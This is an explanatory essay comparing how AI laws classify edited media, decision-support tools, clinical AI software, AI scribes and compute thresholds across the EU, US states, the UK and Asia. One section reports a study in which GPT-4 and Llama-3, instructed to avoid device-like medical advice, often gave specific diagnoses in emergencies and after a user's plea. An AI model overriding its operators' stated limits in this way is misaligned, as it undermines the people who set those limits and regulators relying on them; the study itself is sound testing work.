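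Suppose a news producer uses a commercial generative AI editor to prepare a report on a protest. The producer removes hiss from an interview, replaces the grey sky in a photograph of the crowd with a blue one, and, with the interviewee's consent, clones their voice to fix one misspoken word. The producer then exports and publishes the results. No court has ruled on these cases, so the table gives the most likely answers.

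| Edit | India | California | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hiss | No label | No mark | Probably a hidden mark, but no visible label | Probably no label |
| Replace the sky | Label if the weather matters to the story | Hidden mark | Hidden mark, and a visible label if the change is significant and could confuse people | Probably a label |
| Clone a voice for one word | Unclear | Hidden mark | Hidden mark, and probably an audible label | Probably a clear disclosure |

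In California, the picture needs a mark if the AI inserts a new sky, but not if it only shifts the existing grey to blue, because that is a change of colour. Viewers may be unable to tell the two pictures apart. A provider could therefore redesign its "blue sky" button to recolour the sky instead of replacing it, which would be threshold gaming if the result were equally misleading. In India the method makes no difference. Either edit is probably harmless if the report is about the crowd's demands, but not if it is about people who stood in the rain for six hours.

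The cloned word is the hardest case under the Indian rules. Suppose the interviewee said "Tuesday" but meant "Thursday". The correction is in good faith and gives listeners the right day, so the producer can call it a technical correction that preserves the meaning. But the recording now contains a word the person never spoke, in a voice indistinguishable from theirs. Freshfields' *India Targets Deepfakes and AI Generated Content* includes voice cloning in the regulated category, but that doesn't settle whether the exemption covers a one-word repair. If the speaker were a minister who had got an important figure wrong, the mistake might be news, and the correction would hide it.

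California requires a mark on even a single cloned word, regardless of consent or motive, because its list of exemptions doesn't include voice cloning. China's rules have a similar effect because they name voice imitation as a regulated service.

### Where the laws agree and where editors can choose

The four laws come closest to agreement on removing hiss, which probably needs no visible label under any of them. None sets a minimum percentage of AI content, so one synthetic word in an hour of genuine speech can be enough to bring a recording under the rules. All four place the first duty to mark or label content on the company that supplies the tool.

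Among the laws with an express exemption, India's wording gives producers the most room to argue that an edit is exempt. A producer who wants to avoid a label can call the edit routine, claim good faith, or argue that the change to the meaning wasn't material. The producer also knows the most about the original recording, and a platform that sees only the finished file can rarely disprove these arguments. California's list leaves much less room for argument, but a producer can still avoid a label by choosing a technique on it.

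South Korea's law is even vaguer than India's, but there the company that supplies the tool must decide what counts as "generated". In China, a user can get a file without the visible label by asking for one, but the provider keeps a record of who asked.

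## When does AI support for a decision count as influencing it?

Unlike an edited photograph, which can be compared with the original, a decision made with AI support can rarely be compared with the one the person would have made without it. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing an AI score, nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done without the score. Legislators therefore rely on facts that are easier to establish. The EU AI Act focuses mainly on the task the software is meant to perform, New York City's rules on the weight an employer gives the output, and California's privacy regulations on what the human reviewer does. A tool that ranks CVs can be high-risk under the EU AI Act and fall outside the other two sets of rules.

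### The EU exemption and its four conditions

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading. A system intended for one of these uses is high-risk unless its provider can rely on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such a system as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

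The general test in Article 6(3) would be very open by itself, but the article adds four conditions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive and a provider needs to meet only one condition. There is no separate assessment of risk, so a system can qualify for the exemption even if some risk remains. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the general test, which makes it harder for a provider to rely on a condition's literal wording when the tool plainly influences outcomes.

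The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates. Sorting qualifies only if the categories carry no judgement. In the Commission's example of a visa office, a system may scan files, make them searchable and put them into folders labelled "identity documents" or "travel itinerary". It loses the exemption if it labels documents as more or less useful, hides any of them or comments on the applicant's credibility.

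A system can also qualify if it improves the result of a completed human activity. The draft distinguishes improving a result from reviewing it. The system may refine or verify the work but must not produce a materially different result or change anyone's legal or economic position. Polishing the wording of a finished decision or flagging a contradiction in it qualifies. Software is exempt if it tells an official that the dates on pages 2 and 5 of a refusal don't match, but not if it works out the right date and reverses the refusal, even though the official may reverse it in either case.

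The condition for detecting decision patterns allows AI a larger role. A school may use a system to check whether a teacher's grades deviate from their earlier grading, and someone may change a grade as a result. But the human assessment must come first, the system may only compare it with past decisions, and a person must then properly review both the discrepancy and the original reasons. The system may not infer criteria from old decisions and propose a new grade.

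Finally, a provider can rely on the condition for preparatory tasks, such as indexing and searching. The Commission considers the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions can qualify because it supplies general information, but one that recommends an outcome for the claimant can't, because it has already evaluated the case.

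The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. The draft came out in May, and the consultation ran until 23 July. A September copy of the European Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft, and the final version does not appear to have been published by early December. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) says the draft must first go back to the AI Board and through another round of public comment. Uuk's (2026) account of the Board's 18 November meeting, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not mention the guidelines. Several examples in the transparency guidelines were reversed between the draft and the final text, so providers should treat the examples below as provisional.

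### Profiling and human oversight

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if it serves a listed use, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement.

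This exclusion also applies when a system profiles people other than the applicants. The European Commission describes a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a system could meet the condition on patterns, but if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, it profiles the recruiters and loses the exemption.

The Commission's position is that suppliers can't avoid high-risk status by promising that a human always makes the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't exempt a system from that status. The draft gives the example of a ranking tool that users are free to override, and classes it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

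Human involvement can still help show what task the software performs. If officials complete their own assessment before the software checks its formatting, that order helps show that the software only improves a finished result. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

### Which recruitment tools would be exempt?

In recruitment, small differences in design can determine whether software counts as influencing a decision. The draft exempts software that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications or checks with an official register whether a candidate is a member of the bar. A scheduling tool remains exempt even if it processes requests for a sign-language interpreter, because it uses them to arrange the interview, not to assess the candidate.

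Software can influence recruitment before anyone has applied. The Commission exempts a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen. If the AI chooses the qualifications, the tool is high-risk. This distinction is sensible because a needless degree requirement could exclude more people than any later ranking.

The distinction between searching and shortlisting is less convincing. The draft exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. It treats a sourcing tool as high-risk if the tool searches CVs and online profiles for criteria the recruiter enters, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist. A recruiter who enters "payroll, German, five years" may get the same twenty names from either tool. Most modern search functions also rank their results, with the best matches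 first. A provider that wants the exemption would be safer returning every exact match in alphabetical order.

The classification also depends on who uses the tool. Software that helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy falls outside the recruitment category, even if it improves the candidate's chances, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice. An employer's tool that compared the CV with the vacancy to assess the candidate's suitability would be high-risk.

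### Safety components and the provider's description

AI in regulated products, such as lifts and gas appliances, is classed as high-risk under a separate test. The system must be the product itself or a "safety component" of it, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product or system. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Since the July 2026 amendment, a component fulfils a safety function only if the provider's stated aim is for it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property.

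The change was meant to stop an unclear definition from making too many systems high-risk. Recital 7 of the amending regulation excludes systems meant *solely* for purposes such as convenience or automation, and adds that an AI system doesn't fulfil a safety function merely because a regulated product contains it. Providers can't rely on definitions of the same term in product legislation either, because the Commission's draft treats the AI Act's definition as independent of them, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes.

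A manufacturer often couldn't keep a protective feature from counting as a safety component by describing it as a convenience. Under the recital, the provider determines the intended purpose, but the part of the definition about failure doesn't depend on purpose. Freshfields gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its stated purpose is to save energy, but it can still be a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

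The objection is stronger for features that only monitor for danger. Suppose a lift manufacturer adds a camera system that detects when a scarf is caught in the door and alerts staff, and sells it as a way to reduce service calls. If the system fails, the lift is no more dangerous than one without it, so the manufacturer can argue that the failure endangers nobody. An authority could answer that staff had come to rely on the alerts, or find a brochure that advertises fewer accidents. Without such evidence, the classification could depend on how the manufacturer describes the system.

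### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The AI Act classifies a system before anyone uses it, whereas EU data protection law can apply because of what a customer does with the system's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

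In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused them a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

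The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and the score clearly came from automated processing. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant at least as significantly as the refusal did.

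The Court supported this reading by pointing to a gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so Article 22 would not apply to it and the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from it. The bank would have made the decision but generally couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Two companies could divide the work so that neither owed the applicant an explanation.

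This reasoning makes it difficult to escape Article 22 by adding a nominal human decision after an automated score. It also, awkwardly, makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. The score may count as a decision if a bank rejects everyone below a certain number, but not if the bank investigates each case. The Court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. Low scores nearly always led to refusal in the case before it, so the judgment gives little guidance on lenders who treat the score as one consideration among several.

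### New York City: how much weight does the output have?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools audited for bias and to notify candidates about them. It covers tools whose "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter consults for every candidate could easily count as substantial assistance.

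The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the phrase considerably in its 2023 rules. An output now substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer:

- relies on it alone, with no other factors considered
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

The law does not cover an employer who gives the AI score a weight of 30%, the interview 40% and experience 30%, provided that the score never overrules the other factors. If the score and the interview each count for 50%, the law still does not cover the employer, because the score does not outweigh the interview.

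Weight is a poor measure of influence, however. Suppose an employer gives the AI score a weight of 20% and the interview and experience 40% each, all on scales of 0 to 100. If the remaining candidates differ by at most 5 points on the interview and 5 on experience, those two criteria can together change the total by no more than 4 points (0.4 × 5, twice). If their AI scores differ by up to 60 points, the AI score can change the total by up to 12 (0.2 × 60), so it can decide the order despite having the lowest weight. Many recruiters also use no formula, so there may be no weights to inspect. The rules make it easy for an employer to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

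### Colorado: could the output have changed the result?

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, used a much broader test. It covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision on matters such as employment, lending, housing or health care. A factor was substantial if AI generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer used as a basis for such a decision.

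Nobody had to show that the output had changed the result or outweighed the other criteria, so the word "substantial" did little to limit the law. The act exempted narrow procedural tasks and the detection of decision patterns, in wording very close to the EU's, but it left out the EU's exemptions for preparatory tasks and for improving finished work. It also exempted ordinary technologies such as spreadsheets and spellcheckers, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

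In May 2026, legislators used SB 26-189 to replace "substantial factor" with "materially influence" before the 2024 act's postponed start date of 30 June. The new phrase is close to Article 6(3)'s wording. It suggests a narrower test, since an output can be capable of altering a decision without actually influencing it. How much narrower the law becomes depends on the act's definition and how courts apply it.

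### California: did a person really decide?

In its 2025 regulations on automated decision-making technology, California's privacy agency took nearly the opposite approach to the European Commission. The regulations apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply with this part from 1 January 2027.

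The technology falls outside the regulations if the person reviewing its output knows how to interpret it, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. All three are required, but it doesn't matter how strongly the person agrees with the output. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, for example by supplying a key factor, but the agency removed those words.

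The test has the benefit of giving businesses a reason to employ competent reviewers. But it depends on whether reviewers actually use their authority to judge independently, and a business can document their training and authority more easily than whether they do so.

California's civil rights regulations on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, use a broader definition than the privacy regulations. They cover computational processes that make a decision *or facilitate* human decision-making about employment. An employer whose recruiter carefully reviews every AI ranking may therefore fall outside the privacy regulations but still be answerable under the civil rights regulations if the ranking discriminates.

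### One CV tool under five tests

Suppose a company receives 300 applications for an accounting job and buys a CV tool from a supplier. The first version of the tool only puts the CVs into the same layout. The second also summarizes each CV in five lines, the third also ranks the candidates, and the fourth also rejects everyone below 50th place without a human looking at them. In the first three versions, a trained recruiter makes the decisions and has the authority to depart from the AI output. The recruiter reads the full CVs as well as the output, and gives any ranking less weight than an interview.

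The table gives the most likely answer for each function, considered separately. For Colorado, it uses the 2024 definition, which never took effect but shows how broadly a test of potential influence can apply.

| Function | EU AI Act | New York City | Colorado, 2024 wording | California privacy regulations | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Exempt | Outside | Exempt | Outside | Outside |
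| Summarise | Unclear | Probably outside | Probably covered | Outside | Probably outside |
| Rank | High-risk | Outside | Covered | Outside | Depends on reliance |
| Reject | High-risk | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless an exception applies |

Formatting is easy to classify, because the European Commission's draft lists converting file formats as a preparatory task and New York's rules exclude tools that merely convert or transcribe existing text. But in the EU, formatting is part of a high-risk system if the supplier sells all four functions as one system.

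Summaries are the hardest case. Suppose an applicant's CV explains that they left work for two years to care for a parent, and an AI summary reduces this to "two-year employment gap". The summary contains no score or recommendation, but the applicant may miss out on an interview because of it. Under the Commission's draft, software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk category, while a competence profile that affects shortlisting is high-risk. A summary falls between the two. If the recruiter reads it beside the full CV, the supplier has a reasonable argument that it is preparatory. That argument is weak if the supplier promotes the summary as a replacement for reading CVs. A summary that calls the applicant "unreliable" is both an evaluation and profiling. Colorado's 2024 definition would have avoided the difficulty because it covered any AI content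 that someone used as a basis for the decision.

The laws differ most clearly on the ranking. The EU treats it as high-risk because it evaluates candidates, despite the recruiter's authority. California's privacy regulations don't cover it because of the recruiter's review. In New York, coverage depends on how much weight the ranking carries, and would change if the company let it count for more than the interview. Colorado's present wording is "materially influence", and a ranking that determines which CVs the recruiter reads first would be hard to dismiss as immaterial.

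SCHUFA suggests that the supplier's ranking may itself be a decision under Article 22 if the company almost always follows it. The analogy is closest when the supplier calculates the ranking independently, as SCHUFA calculated its scores. If the company runs the software itself, the applicant can demand an explanation from it directly, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller.

All of these rules cover automatic rejection, subject to the GDPR's exceptions. If the company has a human assistant click "confirm" on all 250 rejections without opening a CV, the EU classification stays the same. New York's law still applies because the company relies on the ranking alone, and California's regulations still apply because the assistant hasn't analysed anything. If the assistant instead opens each CV, understands the ranking and can reverse it, California's privacy regulations may no longer cover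 the company, even if the same 250 people are rejected.

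## When does a clinician's AI tool become a medical device?

US medical device law, like California's privacy regulations, makes an exemption depend on human review. Since 2016, it has exempted some software if a clinician can check the basis of the software's advice. Medicine is a good place to examine this approach because regulators have spent years separating software that supports a clinician from software that acts as a device. They have published dozens of worked examples, and researchers have tested whether language models follow instructions to stay within the exemption.

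US law defines a medical device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and reviews many of them before they go on sale. Software outside the definition is not subject to this regulation or review.

### The four criteria in US law

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took several kinds of software out of the device definition, including administrative systems and electronic patient records. It also exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional reach a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, list the criteria, which Congress added to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 520(o)(1)(E). Exempt software must meet all four:

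- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
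- Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The criterion on images and signals depends on the software's input, so a company can't avoid it by describing the product differently, though it can by changing the input. One FDA example is software that looks for heart attacks using laboratory results and the written report of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Unlike reading the recording itself, reading the report doesn't count as analysing a signal. The software is still a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent.

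Under the criterion on recommendations, the FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single diagnosis or instruction. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so an app that patients use to calculate their insulin doses is a device.

The line between advice and decision depends mostly on whether clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they used, and that the output include relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown. It also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions and, in an emergency, have too little time to consider anything else. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction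 to infection, is therefore a device, however good its explanation is.

In the transcript of the same presentation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Deoras explains that software built on a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its advice. The FDA has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show this, so a company can write the explanations and conclude by itself that clinicians are able to use them. However, the FDA may ask for test results if a product's status is in doubt.

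### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The four criteria are in the statute, so the FDA can change only how it interprets and enforces them. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment was a device, even if no reasonable clinician would choose anything else. Under the January 2026 guidance, such software still fails the criterion on recommendations, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. The same policy covers software that produces a single risk score. The policy is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the requirements again without new legislation.

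Faruq and Deoras illustrate the limits of the policy with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | Too little time to review |
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image | Medical image |
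| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Possible emergency |

The revision removes an incentive to game the threshold. Under the 2022 guidance, a company whose software had found the one sensible treatment had a reason to add an implausible alternative that would help no one, just so the software would give a list instead of an instruction.

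But the software now has to determine, before the clinician sees anything, whether only one option is appropriate. In one FDA example, it may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If it wrongly rules out a rare disease, the clinician gets no reminder of that disease, which a list might have included.

The FDA has not yet decided how to treat generative AI specifically. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that proposed assessing the risk of generative tools on two scales: how far they go from giving information towards acting autonomously, and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't help a developer determine whether its product is a device at all. After the FDA's paper came out, the trade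 publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### AI scribes: from transcript to summary

An AI scribe records a consultation and transcribes what people said. Many scribes also use a language model to write a summary or a referral letter, which requires the software to choose what matters and write new sentences. One product can therefore move from assistance to generation within a single appointment.

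In April 2025, guidance from NHS England, which runs England's public health service, described products that only transcribe as "likely not medical devices" and those that use generative AI to summarise as likely to qualify, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The clearest enforcement came from NHS England as the buyer, rather than from the device regulator. Two months after the guidance, it told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet its standards, as HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported. SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, told its members that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I device status, the lowest risk class.

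The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a different view on 29 July 2026. Under its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a device if it only produces transcripts, summaries or draft letters for a clinician to review and adds nothing that would affect clinical decisions. It may also suggest clinical codes, the standard labels for conditions in patient records, if it matches them to terms that someone explicitly used. A scribe becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it decides which tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval.

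The European Commission wants AI summaries marked because they go beyond minor editing, while the MHRA treats a summary as administrative work. The two laws have different aims, so these positions are consistent, but a summary can affect treatment without recommending anything. Suppose a patient says, "My sister thinks I have angina," and the scribe writes "angina" in the summary. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of this kind of error, where software mistakes a hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. If the clinician misses it, the next doctor will find a diagnosis in the record that nobody made. The scribe could even suggest the code for angina without becoming a medical device, because the patient said the word.

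The MHRA classifies a product by the purpose that its manufacturer gives it in the instructions, labelling and advertising. In one pair of examples, two AI scribes work identically and produce the same summaries, but only one is a device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not change the classification if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. Inventing a diagnosis by mistake does not in itself give a scribe a medical purpose, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to design against known risks such as invented content.

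The guidance is less clear about scribes whose notes nobody reviews. The MHRA's example of an autonomous device both saves its notes without review and orders tests. The examples don't clearly cover a scribe that saves unreviewed summaries but orders nothing, or one that asks for approval but lets users approve a whole day's notes with one click.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) said it was concerned that the MHRA would not class all such products as devices. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates objected that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reported that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened a formal investigation into scribes in NHS hospitals on 6 August, a week after the guidance came out.

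### Do language models stay on the exempt side?

A manufacturer can instruct a language model to give only advice that the exemption allows. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether such instructions work on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was an unauthorised support tool in a doctor's office, that it must not replace or direct a professional's judgement, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

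The researchers then asked for advice in five medical fields. In each field they asked a routine question about preventive care, then asked about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each type of request. They also repeated the experiment with instructions that included 48 examples of exempt and regulated software copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

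None of the final answers about preventive care were device-like. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, and adding the 48 examples left these overall rates unchanged. After the intern's plea, the share was lower with the examples than with the short instructions for GPT-4 (68% versus 80%) but higher for Llama-3 (76% versus 36%). These last differences could be due to chance, since there were few answers and only five scenarios, but the examples clearly didn't prevent device-like answers.

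Weissman and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and they used instructions alone, without the filters or separate checking software that a commercial product could add. They also didn't ask clinicians to review the answers, so the study tested whether instructions control the output but not whether a professional can check it. The FDA's new policy on single recommendations would make little difference to the emergency results, because urgent advice still fails the criterion on independent review.

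Device-like advice can be good advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, and some were things a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions perfectly might have withheld that advice. Their judgement seems too generous in Llama-3's case, though, because their table lists aspirin among its suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

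The main difficulty for a regulator is that the same model, with the same declared purpose, gave exempt advice in response to one question and device-like advice in response to the next. NHS England warns of a similar problem with scribes, that a user's instructions can unintentionally take the output beyond the product's purpose.

### What a clinician needs to check the output

A test based on human review works only if the reviewer has enough time, the right skills and a usable explanation, and calling the software "support" doesn't provide any of these.

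Checking the software's output reduces the time it saves. Suppose a GP sees 30 patients a day and a scribe saves three minutes on each note, or 90 minutes a day. If comparing each note with the transcript takes two minutes, the saving falls to 30 minutes. A busy GP will be tempted to rely on memory instead, which may be enough to notice an invented symptom but is less likely to reveal an omitted one, especially at the end of the day.

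How well a clinician can check an AI tool's output depends on what needs checking and on the clinician's expertise. The doctor who held the consultation is probably the best person to judge whether a note is accurate. But that doctor can't easily tell whether the software makes more errors with certain accents, which NHS England lists as a risk, because finding out requires comparing many notes. A specialist may also spot a bad recommendation that an intern would follow, although the exemption treats both as health care professionals.

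Explanations are the most disputed requirement. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that language models can't satisfy the FDA's criterion because their output is really based on a series of probabilities that no clinician can usefully inspect, and any reasons a model generates afterwards are just more output. A citation may be invented, or it may be real but not support the claim.

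This argument goes too far if "basis" means the medical grounds for a recommendation rather than the process that produced it. If a tool cites a guideline that recommends a certain antibiotic, a doctor can check that the guideline does recommend it and that it fits the patient's condition. If both are true, it hardly matters how the model found the answer. The FDA's recommendations also concern sources, data and validation rather than a complete account of each calculation. But the point about citations still holds, because a doctor can't tell a good citation from a bad one without opening the source, which takes time.

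Weissman criticizes the test in an interview in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics*. He says that neither a "time-critical emergency" nor understanding the basis of a recommendation is clearly defined, and calls for more empirical work on both.

### Would a wider definition delay useful tools?

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA was already regulating too much. They said it had imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute and so held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".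 It also notes that the FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

The concern about delay is strongest for general-purpose tools. The FDA traditionally authorises a device for a specific use, but a language model can answer questions about almost any disease. Weissman and colleagues suggest that such tools may need a new kind of authorisation for general decision support, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess safety across so many uses. Until that authorisation exists, classing such a tool as a device could keep it off the market altogether.

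The argument is weaker for British scribes. Scribes could spare clinicians a lot of paperwork, and the trade association techUK welcomes the clarity of the new guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). But NHS England had required only Class I status for summaries, and the MHRA requires outside certification only from Class IIa upwards. The earlier rule therefore cost suppliers much less than full certification would have.

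Scribes that aren't medical devices must still meet NHS England's clinical safety standard if they are for use in the NHS. However, their manufacturers don't have device manufacturers' legal duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Monitoring and reporting could reveal errors that individual clinicians miss, and they needn't delay a product's launch. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about generative devices before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

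## When does a model's scale, capability or modification trigger duties?

Medical device law classifies software mainly by its purpose. A general-purpose model can suggest a diagnosis, write a news article and rank job applicants, so its purpose is a poor guide to how dangerous it could be. Laws on the models themselves rely mostly on how much computation went into training. The EU also uses computation to decide whether a company that changes someone else's model has adjusted an existing model or made a new one.

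### Why lawmakers count computation

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the training text well. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With 120 billion parameters, the same training would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

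Models with more parameters and more training data have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the Commission prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also considered it unfeasible to list precisely what a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, similarly describe computation as an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

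| Law | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk, which adds duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer has transparency duties |
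| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California, from 1 January 2027 |

The EU thresholds allow exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose below 10^23 FLOP. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can contest its classification. In California and New York, by contrast, a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition, however capable it is.

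Developers can't stay under California's threshold by splitting training into stages. The total includes fine-tuning (further training, usually on less data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law firm Davis Polk reports that New York also counts later training. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, as the think tank AEI notes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

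### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It would be odd to make a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters responsible for how another company trained it.

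Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifiers is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company then trains the model further three times, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Each change is below the threshold, but together they use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 75% of the original computation.

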